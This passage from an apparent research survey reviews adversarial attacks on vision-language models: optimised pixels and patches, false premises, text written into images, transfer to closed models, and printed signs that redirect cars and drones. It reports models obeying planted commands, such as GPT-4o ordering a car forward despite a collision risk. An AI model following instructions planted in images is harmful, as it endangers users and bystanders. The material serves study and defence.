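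The patches gave less precise control. In Liang and colleagues' test, the attacker could hide a person but not choose where a wrong box would appear. Fernandez and colleagues could obtain a particular driving action in about three-quarters of frames, but they measured the rest of the description only by the hazards it omitted and its similarity to the original. Neither team tried to make a model state an arbitrary false fact. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues found in *When Background Matters* (2026) that slight changes to the diagnostically irrelevant background of a medical image can produce plausible wrong diagnoses, even from closed models such as GPT-5.

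An attacker with full access to a model can use pixels to control the exact wording of its answer, as with the fixed-sentence patches in *Image Hijacks*. However, a written instruction was still more reliable for making the model reason from a false fact.

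## When do they produce hallucinated content?

Vision-language models describe things that are not in the image even without an attack. This happens most often when the image gives weak evidence and the context makes a particular object likely. An attacker can therefore make hallucinations more frequent by changing pixels to weaken the evidence or adding text to strengthen the expectation, without having to choose the false content.

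### Hallucination without an attack

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested how expectation leads to errors in *When Prompts Override Vision*. One of their photographs shows a baseball game with a bat but no cap. They asked models whether the picture contained a bat, a statue (absent and unrelated) and a cap (absent but likely). They also asked what logo was on the batter's cap. The correct answer is that there is no cap. The table gives the share of correct answers on about 3,000 pictures.

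| Model | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Likely object absent | Question assumes the likely object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

The models were usually right about the bats and statues, so poor vision probably does not explain most of their errors about the caps. Software labeled which objects were absent, so a few of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

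*NoLan* (2026) found that when LLaVA hallucinated, its image encoder could still detect whether the object was there, which also points to the language model as the source. *DO-Bench* (2026) varied visual evidence and contextual expectation separately. Cropping the picture around an object often corrected models that had wrongly denied it was present, while a stronger contextual hint often led models to report an object they had correctly said was absent. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that a model can attend strongly to part of an image and still write something that does not match it, so weak attention to the image does not fully explain hallucination.

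Models can describe an image that nobody sent. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models questions about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call this a mirage rather than a hallucination because the model invents the whole input instead of adding details to a real one. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten models responded to 45–88% of blank or wrong images as if the images contained the evidence needed. Further training lowered this to 3–18%, but the models then also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

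### How researchers count invented content

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 detailed human annotations of each picture and asked it to judge every sentence of a model's description. They decided against CHAIR, an older measure that compares the objects named in a caption with a list of the objects in the picture, because it covers only 80 kinds of object and ignores wrong colours, positions and relationships.

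In one comparison on LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 45% of the sentences about clean images and 53% of those about attacked images, while two human experts found them in 42% and 48%. GPT-4's rates were higher probably because it counted some real objects as invented when the annotations did not mention them.

Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, studied attacks that hide an object from the model. They listed the objects that appeared only in the caption of the attacked image, so as not to blame the attack for objects the model had already invented, and then used a separate model to look for them in the picture. They found that attacks which suppress the evidence for an object often lead the model to invent another one in its place. Making the hidden region resemble its background instead reduced these inventions by up to a factor of three.

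Hallucination rates under attack need to be compared with the rate for clean images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues highlight a result in which 75.7% of the words in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions belonged to hallucinated content. The rate was already 71.7% for clean images, so the attack added only 4 percentage points. The attack also made the descriptions shorter, and the average number of hallucinated words per description fell from 79 to 75.

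### Disturbing the model's attention

*Mirage in the Eyes* uses attention sinks, which are tokens that receive an unusually large share of the attention from later tokens, although they often have little meaning. On LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of sinks were tokens such as punctuation marks and articles.

Sinks tend to appear where a description moves from what is clearly visible to looser remarks about the scene. Models probably learn this structure from training captions, which often end with a summary or speculation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that sentences after a sink matched the picture less well. They suggest that the sink token holds a partial and sometimes wrong summary of the input, and that the model then relies too heavily on that summary.

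The attack makes small changes to the whole image to encourage attention sinks. It has no target text, so the attacker does not choose the false details. In one example, InstructBLIP correctly described a dog leaping for a frisbee at a swimming pool. After the attack, it still described the dog and the frisbee but placed them in a stadium with a large audience.

The table gives the share of hallucinated sentences when the researchers asked each model for a detailed description. The attacker had full access to each model. As a control, the researchers also added random noise of the same size.

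| Model | Clean image | Attack, 2/255 | Noise, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 64.9% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 60.3% | 57.4% | 65.1% | 57.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 58.7% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 56.3% | 51.8% |

More than half of the sentences contained hallucinations before any attack. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the attack added at most about 3 points, and random noise raised the rate as much or more on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. At 8/255, the attack added 3 to 6 points, more than noise did on every model, which is better evidence of a real but small effect.

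The method of picking words from the model's probabilities affected the hallucination rate more than the attack did. On clean images, InstructBLIP's rate was 49%, 63% or 68%, depending on the method, while the attack's largest effect in the main tests was about 11 points. Researchers who compare an attacked model with a clean one therefore have to use the same method for both.

The attack had a larger effect on models with certain measures against hallucination, but not with others. One measure, OPERA, penalises attention sinks as the model generates text. It lowered MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate on clean images to 44%, but the attack brought it back up to 57–61%. These tests had no random-noise control, so they do not show how much of the rise required an optimised image.

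Attention sinks may not fully explain the hallucinations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues stopped each description before a sink appeared, and the attack still raised the share of hallucinated words on InstructBLIP from 53% to 63–70%. The altered image apparently affected the text before the sink as well.

In most tests, the attack also lowered accuracy on short-answer questions about images, by at most 9 points. But accuracy can be a poor measure of how much visual information a model has lost. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on common image tests when the images were missing.

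The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 points on GPT-4o mini and 5.3 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash, both commercial models. These two models are now old, and the four open models date from 2023, so the high baselines and the size of the effect may not apply to current systems.

### Making the next word as uncertain as possible

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, tried to make models as uncertain as possible about the next token. They measured uncertainty as entropy:

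H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens

Here p is the probability of each token. With four possible tokens and natural logarithms:

- probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give H ≈ 0.17;
- probabilities of 25% each give H ≈ 1.39.

The researchers calculated entropy over the 50 most probable tokens. For a clean screenshot of a web page, it stayed below 0.6 on four small open models, and random noise hardly changed it. With no limit on the pixel changes, the best attack on the whole image raised entropy to an average of 5.1 times the clean or random-noise value, whichever was higher. Changes too faint to see raised it to 2.3 times that baseline.

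Hoscilowicz and Janicki sorted the resulting failures into five modes:

- **Blindness:** the model claims that it cannot see the image.
- **Subtle:** the model gets the general subject right but gives wrong or uninformative details.
- **Language switch:** the model starts writing in a non-English script.
- **Delusional:** the model confidently describes objects that are not there.
- **Collapse:** the model repeats itself or stops making sense.

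Delusional answers and some subtle errors are hallucinations. The other failure modes may disrupt a service without giving the user false information about the image. Collapse usually came with the highest entropy, while delusional and subtle answers came with smaller increases, so higher entropy does not always mean more hallucination.

They also tested a patch, altering only a square in the middle of the screenshot, about 9% of its area. They suggest that website owners could use such a patch to keep AI agents from operating their pages. In the best configuration, entropy rose to 3.4 times the baseline on Qwen3-VL, 4.4 times on Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2 times on LLaVA-1.5, but only 1.2 times on LLaVA-1.6.

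The answers also varied. LLaVA-1.5 described a person wearing a necklace, and LLaVA-1.6 described two separate photographs joined together. Qwen3-VL refused to help, and Qwen2.5-VL replied that it could not see any image. A patch can evidently cause a hallucination, but this test does not show how often, because it measured entropy and gave only single examples of the answers.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested commercial models only with changes to the whole image. With no limit on the changes, GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro fluently described things that were not there, such as a football match. Grok 4 refused, calling the picture a jailbreak attempt, and Gemini 3.0 correctly described it as static or noise. When the changes were faint, every model described the web page accurately.

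The successful images looked like noise, but the researchers do not report what the commercial models wrote about ordinary random noise. Models often invent content for blank or unrelated images, so the optimised pattern may explain only part of the result.

### False premises in the prompt

An attacker can cause hallucinations without changing the image by asking about an object that isn't in it. When Khayatan and colleagues asked about the logo on a cap that wasn't in the image, every model they tested did worse than when asked whether there was a cap. LLaVA-1.5 rejected the false premise only 6% of the time.

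*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models find it harder to reject an absent object when it resembles a real one. For example, one of its 258 photographs contains a newspaper but no magazine. Across ten models, average accuracy was 97% when they were asked whether the real object was present and 78% when they were asked about the lookalike. The models were also asked questions that assumed an absent object was present, such as whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of the picture. They rejected the premise 73% of the time when the absent object was not a lookalike, but only 44% of the time when it was. With a second automatic judge, this last figure was 42%.

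Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered average accuracy on the lookalike premises from 61% to 40% across the five models with a reasoning mode. In more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors, the model had correctly answered that the same object was absent when asked about it directly. When asked where a licence plate was, Qwen3.5-Plus produced reasoning that there was no plate but that it had to answer anyway, then substituted a nearby sign.

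A false number in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. Models often corrected the number when there were few objects but increasingly accepted it as the count rose. Disabling a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced these errors by at least 40%. This is stronger evidence that the models were copying from the prompt than a correlation would be.

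No attacker took part in these tests. An outsider could plant a premise in a ready-made prompt or a retrieved document, but the user's own question might weaken its effect. The answer could also be misleading. For example, if a jewellery seller supplies a prompt that asks where the gold hallmark is on a plated ring, the model may invent a location, but the claim that a hallmark exists comes from the seller.

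### False words and misleading shapes in the picture

Words in an image can also make a model report things that are not there, which extends the label effect seen with sticky notes. In *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026), Qi, Cui and colleagues added false captions to every frame of short videos. One video showed a person securing wooden beams, while the caption described someone cutting metal. The models answered multiple-choice questions in which one of the four options matched the false caption.

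With false captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 60–73% of questions correctly on three video collections, and Qwen3-VL-30B answered 16–35%. These figures don't show how many errors the captions caused, because a weaker model would also score lower without false captions. But random guessing would score 25%, so the captions must have led Qwen3-VL-30B towards wrong answers on the collection where it scored 16%.

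Here the person who writes the caption chooses the false content, so the model's answer is misleading if it serves that person's aim. Multiple-choice questions also leave the model little room to invent anything else, so this is weaker evidence about open-ended descriptions.

Changes to an image can also make a model report a chosen object that is absent. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to redraw photographs for this purpose. In one picture, it reshaped a banana's stem to look slightly like the edge of a knife, and several models then reported a knife. The method worked on 28–32% of photographs on three open models, excluding photographs in which the model had reported the object before the change. When people checked the new pictures, 89% of their responses agreed that the object was absent, so some pictures may have been ambiguous enough to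 mislead a person as well.

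## Which route works on models the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker can write false words into a picture without any access to the model that will process it. Optimising pixels requires at least some of that model's weights, a substitute model with public weights, or many replies from the target model. The table shows what each approach requires.

| Approach | Weights | Queries to the target | Computing | The user's question |
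|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable words in the image | None | None | Almost none | Needed only if the words have to fit it |
| Pixels optimised on the target itself | All | None | Up to 12 hours on one graphics processor in *Image Hijacks*; much more for very large models | Not needed if the attacker optimises over many questions |
| Pixels matched to another picture through the target's encoder | Image encoder only | None | Less than for the whole model | Not needed |
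| Pixels optimised on other models | Those of the other models | None | Grows with the number of models | Not needed to change a description |
| Pixels adjusted according to the target's replies | None | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Mostly on the target's side | Used during the attack; a new question weakens the effect |

Written words worked on closed models in several of the experiments above, including those on medical images. But an attacker who doesn't know which model will process the picture can't be sure that it will follow a written command. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* tested this on a photograph of a tiger. Every model could copy the added words, but only the largest LLaVA model, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models obeyed a simple command to give an unrelated reply. Only the GPT-4 models obeyed a harder command to describe a cat instead.

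### Written words against optimised pixels

The same study, from October 2025, contains the closest direct comparison of the two routes. In it, Ruizhe Zhu showed 500 photographs of cats and dogs to LLaVA-Next-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and asked it to choose the breed from four options. The model was right 91.0% of the time. Zhu then picked one of the wrong breeds at random for each photograph and tried to make the model choose it.

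One attack wrote a command into the photograph, and the others changed pixels across the whole image. Every attack had the same limit on how much it could change each pixel, so the command had to be faint. Computing gradients on a model of this size would have taken too much hardware, so Zhu optimised the pixels with two methods that needed less computation. The first used a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters as a substitute. The second used only the image encoder, which the two models share, and moved each photograph's vectors towards the average for the target breed.

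The table gives the best result for each route.

| Limit on each pixel | Words: any wrong breed | Words: target breed | Pixels: any wrong breed | Pixels: target breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.2% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 66.6% | 65.4% | 32.6% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 77.0% | 76.6% | 46.2% | 12.6% |

When the written command caused an error, the model nearly always chose the target breed. The optimised pixels also caused many errors, but the model chose the target breed in few of them. Even without an attack, the model was wrong 9% of the time. If those errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the target breed in about 3% of trials.

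The pixel results in the table are also too favorable to the attacker, because Zhu altered the image after the model's software had resized and divided it, which an outsider could not do. When the changes had to be made to the original photograph, the model chose the target breed in only 4.0–5.4% of trials, hardly more than 3%.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the pixel attacks. Zhu tried 15 layouts of the text at each limit and reported the best ones, chosen on the same 500 photographs. This could have raised the rates by a few points, but it can't explain a gap of 64 points. The choice of model matters more, because Zhu picked LLaVA-Next-72B as the only open model in the earlier test that obeyed a written command. On a small model, the result could easily have been reversed, since small models often ignore such commands and an attacker is more likely to have enough compute to calculate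 their gradients.

The test therefore shows that words did better than pixel attacks on a large model that the attacker lacked the resources to optimise against. It did not include pixel attacks that used gradients from the 72-billion-parameter model or a better transfer method.

### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, made the most thorough attempt to transfer a jailbreak. They used more than 40 open VLMs, most from a family whose members differ in known ways, such as image encoder, language model or training data, so they could check which similarities help an attack transfer. They optimised each image to make a model answer many different harmful requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and useful the answers were.

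Each image worked only on the model it was made on. This was true even when another model shared the same encoder or language model, and whether or not the language model had undergone safety training. Optimising one image on eight models together took about as many steps as optimising it on one. The image then worked on all eight, but not on any other model.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases, such as models that had started from identical weights and differed only in having some extra training data. An image made on one of these models raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made on. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. An image that produced a score of about 87.5% after one pass through the training data produced about 40% after three passes, and the score without an attack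 was about 30% at that point.

Images transferred strongly only when the researchers optimised them on eight models closely related to the target, and even then they failed on a related model that had gone through an additional training stage. An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model, although a company that makes small changes to a public model may be more exposed.

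These results agree with *Image Hijacks*, in which no image worked on a model it had not been optimised on. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since reported image jailbreaks that transfer after being optimised on a single open model.

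### Changed descriptions that did transfer

Attacks that change what a model reports in a picture have been much more successful on closed models. Like the attack that turned a tank into an ambulance, they alter one picture so that its encoding matches another's, but they use several public encoders instead of the target's own. If the attack transfers, a commercial model given the altered picture describes the other one.

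Early versions of this attack rarely worked on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the failures and found that the changes looked much like uniform noise, with no clear trace of the second picture. They estimated that in about a fifth of the failures, the model described the picture vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". They improved the attack by comparing parts of the pictures instead of only the whole, so that the changes picked up more of the second picture's detail.

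Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, developed the method further and tested it on models from late 2026. In both studies, the main results come from 100 pairs of pictures, and each pixel could change by at most 16/255. An AI judge compared the model's description of the altered picture with a description of the second picture, and counted a success if the similarity was above 0.3. The researchers also counted how many keywords for the second picture appeared in the model's description. The table gives the share of pairs that passed each test.

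| Model | Judged similar | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Li and colleagues, 2025:* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| *Zhao and colleagues, 2026:* | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

The first column uses a lenient measure of success. On GPT-4o, 95% of the altered pictures counted as successes, but only 13% produced a description with every keyword. An attacker has a good chance of making the model report roughly the wrong subject, but will usually fail to make it report particular details.

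Claude was the hardest target in 2025 and the easiest of the three in 2026. Improvement in the attack doesn't fully explain this change, because the 2025 method also reached 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 40% on the two GPT-6 models. So a newer model is not necessarily more robust, and neither developer has had a lasting advantage.

The exact success rates are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report 58%, 72% and 76% for their main method on GPT-6 Luna in different parts of the same paper, and they note that later tests may give different results because companies update their models. Success also depends on the size of the change to the image. With a limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 44–51% of pairs on the GPT-6 models, and with a limit of 4/255 it succeeded on no more than 20%.

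*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), by another team, reports a similar pattern in a larger sample of 1,000 pairs for each of five commercial models (three versions of GPT-5.6, plus Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). Its attack succeeded on 66.7% of pairs on average. The strongest earlier attack in that comparison averaged about 45%, and Zhao and colleagues' method had also beaten that attack in their own tests. Each team's attack came first in its own comparison, so the ranking of methods is less certain than the finding that altered images can change the descriptions given by models the attacker cannot inspect.

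Models that reason before they answer were no safer. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 94% of pairs against OpenAI's o1, and Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% against its successor, o3. Sometimes o3 noted suspicious marks in the picture but still described the content the attacker chose. Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning in text does not change the visual features the encoder supplies.

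These results also help explain why the pixel attacks did so badly in Zhu's comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested an older attack that relies on a single encoder, and it succeeded on 0–3% of pairs against the three 2026 models in the table. Zhu's attacks each relied on one substitute model or one encoder, so they were probably far from the best available. A fairer comparison would test written words and one of the newer transfer attacks on the same pictures and the same closed model.

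All of these attacks changed the whole image, so they are only indirect evidence about patches, which have less room for the features of another picture. The patch that Aichberger and colleagues made for three Llama models failed on a fourth.

### Why descriptions may transfer better than obedience

The two sets of results are compatible because the attackers had different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. Li, Zhao and their colleagues fitted each image to one target picture and needed the model's description to match that picture only roughly.

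Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for the failed jailbreaks. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, whereas attacks on its internal vectors usually can't, because two models may process the same input in the same way but represent it differently. They begin with a simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here x is the input, φ(x) is the vector the network computes from it, and w is a set of weights that turns the vector into an output. If a second network rotates all its internal vectors and adjusts its weights to compensate, it gives exactly the same output as the first for every input. An attacker's change to x therefore changes the output of both networks by the same amount.

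If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal vector, the results differ:

- the first network's output changes by w · δ;
- the second network's output changes by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

The attacker chose δ to point in the most damaging direction for the first network, but that direction is different in the second. If the rotation between them is random, the average size of δ's effect falls to about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions in the vector. With H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

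Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but the same problem may arise in a VLM. Developers train the converter between the image encoder and the language model, such as LLaVA's matrix W, separately for each model. When Gupta and colleagues gave 100 images to different VLMs, no two models they could compare produced similar converted vectors. A pattern that produces harmful compliance through one converter may therefore have little effect through another.

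They tested this by leaving out the converter and optimising changes directly on the vectors that enter the language model. These changes did transfer to other models. An outsider can't insert such vectors into someone else's system, but the result suggests that the conversion is a large part of why image jailbreaks don't transfer.

Text does not pass through the converter, and Gupta and colleagues found that optimised text could transfer between models. They optimised strings on two VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others, without any image. A single string's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the other models, and success tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. So a text attack that depends on an optimised string may still fail on an unknown target. An ordinary sentence has a better chance, because its meaning is the same for any model that can read it.

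The theory does not fully explain why changed descriptions often succeed. Altering a picture changes the model's input, so by the plain meaning of the terms it is an attack on the input, which should transfer. Gupta and colleagues instead treat images as changes to internal vectors, because that is how images reach the language model. But this seems to predict that changed descriptions should also fail.

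The difference probably lies in what the rest of the model has to do. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the encoder produces the features of a bicycle. Each model's converter has learned to turn its own encoder's bicycle features into tokens that lead the language model to write about bicycles. The attacker doesn't need to know how the converter works, because everything after the encoder works normally. The attacker only needs different encoders to respond to some of the same visual details, which is likely because they all learn to recognise everyday objects.

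To make a model obey, the image has to put the language model into a state that normal pictures don't produce. Developers don't train converters to create that state from a particular pattern, so the attacker has to exploit the details of one converter and one language model, and those details differ in other models. This would explain why sharing an encoder did not help attacks transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

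No one has yet tested this explanation cleanly, because the experiments on descriptions and on jailbreaks differed in their models and methods as well as their goals. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised for particular wording through whole VLMs, while Zhao and colleagues matched pictures through encoders. Cui and colleagues attribute part of the earlier failure to the demand for exact words, and their own attack rewards replies with a similar meaning. If they are right, some of the gap between the description and jailbreak results comes from the methods and may shrink as the methods improve.

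### Patches made from the model's replies

An attacker can avoid the problem of transfer by developing the attack on the target itself, using only its written replies. Ai and colleagues did this in their November 2026 patch study, with some success even on closed models. The attacker needs no weights, probabilities or substitute VLM, but must be able to query the target repeatedly with altered copies of the same picture.

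The patch's effect depends on its pattern, not just on hiding part of the picture. When Ai and colleagues blacked out regions of the picture without adding a pattern, the similarity to the target text was only 0.46–0.48 on three open models, compared with 0.84–0.87 with the pattern.

They also tested how much the attacker needs to know about the final picture and question. On BLIP-2, the score fell from about 0.84 to about 0.78 with questions from a different collection, to 0.72–0.74 with different pictures, and to 0.68–0.69 when both were different. The patch evidently kept some of its effect, since replies to clean pictures usually score between 0.4 and 0.5. These scores are average similarities, so they don't show how often the attack succeeded.

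Ai and colleagues compared attacks with different levels of access to the model. Their own, which works without the weights, scored 0.81, compared with 0.85 for an attack that used only the encoder and 0.91–0.93 for attacks with full access. On these figures, losing access to the weights makes an attack weaker but not useless. The main drawback is the number of queries needed, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that strict query limits or high prices on a commercial service would make the attack harder to carry out.

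## Which route works in the physical world?

In published tests, both readable words and optimised patches have kept working after being printed and then altered by the light and the camera. Words have the stronger record because they worked on commercial models whose weights the attacker did not have, while the best-documented printed patches worked on open models.

### What the camera does to a patch and to a word

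Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, so a patch's colours shift when it is printed. The light in the scene then brightens, darkens or tints them. Doubling the distance between the camera and the patch leaves the patch with a quarter of the pixels. A flat print looks about half as wide when viewed 60 degrees from head-on. If the camera moves, neighbouring colours blur together.

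Any of these changes can spoil an optimised texture, because its effect depends on particular combinations of pixel values, often in fine detail that blur and distance remove. Optimising over simulated distortions helps only if they resemble the real camera's. *AngleRoCL*, a 2025 paper on printable patches, describes keeping patches effective across viewing angles as a critical challenge.

People design lettering to survive the same changes. A letter is a few thick strokes that contrast with their background, and it remains the same letter in another colour, size or typeface. Vision models have also learned from huge numbers of photographs of signs and labels in varied light. Words therefore already have much of the robustness that a patch can get only through optimisation. They fail when the model cannot read them, as mostly happened with the smallest type in Balakrishnan and colleagues'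 tests.

### Printed instructions when the question is unknown

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues put printed instructions on everyday objects such as paper bags and books. Their attacker never interacts with the target system and doesn't know what the user will ask, but does know the assistant's name. The researchers tested ten versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini and Llama 3.2 in two simulators, one of city streets and one of building interiors. They gave the models more than 100 different requests to answer questions, plan tasks or give directions.

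Ling and colleagues summarise the simulated success rates as 70–98%, but their full results vary more. Of the 60 combinations of model, simulator and task, 47 reached 70%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35%, and GPT-4o mini ranged from 20% on questions about streets to 96% on indoor navigation. Ling and colleagues suggest Haiku is worse at interpreting text in pictures. If so, its low rates do not mean it recognised the instructions as an attack.

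They then printed the instructions and tested them on a small ground vehicle whose camera sent pictures to a server, where a VLM chose each movement. They ran the tests in an office, elsewhere in a building and outdoors. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials on the largest Llama model and 92–98% on the other five models. The table shows how the results changed with viewing conditions. Ten volunteers also rated how easily they could read the text, from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (very clear).

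| Condition | Success rate, lowest to highest of six models | Readability to people |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 61–100% | 5 |
| Night | 55–97% | 3 |
| 1 metre away | 81–99% | 5 |
| 3 metres away | 50–89% | 4 |
| 5 metres away | 5–36% | 2 |
| Seen from the front | 67–99% | 5 |
| Seen from 45° | 53–82% | 4 |
| Seen from 60° | 3–31% | 3 |
| Sharp picture | 67–99% | 5 |
| Moderate motion blur | 64–82% | 4 |
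| Heavy motion blur | 25–55% | 2 |

Distance had a large effect on the attack, while darkness had little. At 5 metres, a print covers about a twenty-fifth of the pixels it covers at 1 metre. Distance protects a moving vehicle less, because its camera gets closer to things as it drives. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle, which is fair up to 20 degrees but not at 60.

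How easily people can read the text only roughly predicts whether the attack will work. The volunteers gave text at night and text seen from 60 degrees the same readability score of 3, but the attack succeeded far more often at night. In the simulators, text tilted by 45 degrees was still perfectly clear to people, but the attack's success rate on the six models fell to 34–65%.

These rates may be somewhat too high, because an attack counted as successful if the target word appeared anywhere in the reply. A target word can also be an ordinary navigation command, which the model might have given anyway. The results tables include no rates for scenes without the printed text, so they do not show how often this happened.

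### Signs that redirect a vehicle

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University studied signs that carry commands for a robot or vehicle, and also measured what happens without an attack. They assume an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights, but can query the model beforehand and knows the task and the system's standing instructions. An automatic search tries different wordings and colours and keeps the sign that works on the most pictures of a scene.

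The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, a driving system called DriveLM had to choose an action from real street photographs. In the second, a search drone had to identify a police car. In the third, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing. The drone images came from simulators, and the researchers added the signs digitally in all three tasks.

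They also printed signs for a small robotic car. A second vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the model to order the car forward. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
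| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Robotic car, sign on the other vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The often-quoted figure of at least 87% on a real vehicle therefore applies only to GPT-4o. InternVL often gave the unsafe answer even without a sign, so the signs added only 25–37 percentage points on the robotic car. Some other headline figures also vary. Burbano and colleagues report a highest rate of 95.5% for aerial tracking, above the rates in their main results. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives 68.1% for drone landing.

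GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the signs did not stop it from recognising the scene. In one trial with the robotic car, it noted the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, then ordered the car forward because of the sign. Better vision alone would not prevent this command effect.

The signs also worked in a simulated flight, where the drone's view changed as it moved. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

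### Signs that the models ignored

A legible command does not always work. In two of Burbano and colleagues' examples, someone held up a plain sign telling the car to go, but GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians. When the researchers changed only the colours of one sign, the model told the car to proceed. This change could be chance, because the model's replies vary from run to run.

A larger test gives better evidence that appearance matters. On the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in 25.5% of trials on GPT-4o, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.8%. The wording mattered even more, since optimised colours with poorly chosen words reached only 6.3%. Plain black and white lettering should be easy for the model to process, so legibility probably doesn't explain the effect of colour. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the lead researchers, says in UC Santa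 Cruz's announcement that the team is still trying to understand why the model's answers change.

Signs, like patches, can be fitted too closely to one picture. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing picture, success on GPT-4o rose to 84% on those pictures but fell to 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many pictures succeeded on 71% of new ones. On InternVL, even signs designed for many pictures did worse in new scenes, with success on aerial tracking falling from 92.5% to 66.5%.

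The researchers also added artificial rain to the new pictures, and InternVL's rates rose by about 10 points on both drone tasks. There is no obvious reason why rain would help an attack, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

Models can also misjudge which signs to obey. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two tests on edited street scenes in which the user told the car to drive ahead. In one, the model turned because of a roadside advertisement. In the other, it drove on despite a genuine road-closure sign. These are single examples, but they show why a developer can't solve the problem just by making a model less responsive to signs.

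### A printed patch that controls the reply

A printed patch can control a model's exact words. In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Liu, Chen and Hu printed patches, placed them in real scenes and took 100 photographs. They had no access to the models' weights but could send up to 10,000 queries and see the replies. They attacked the same four early open models as in *Pandora's Box*.

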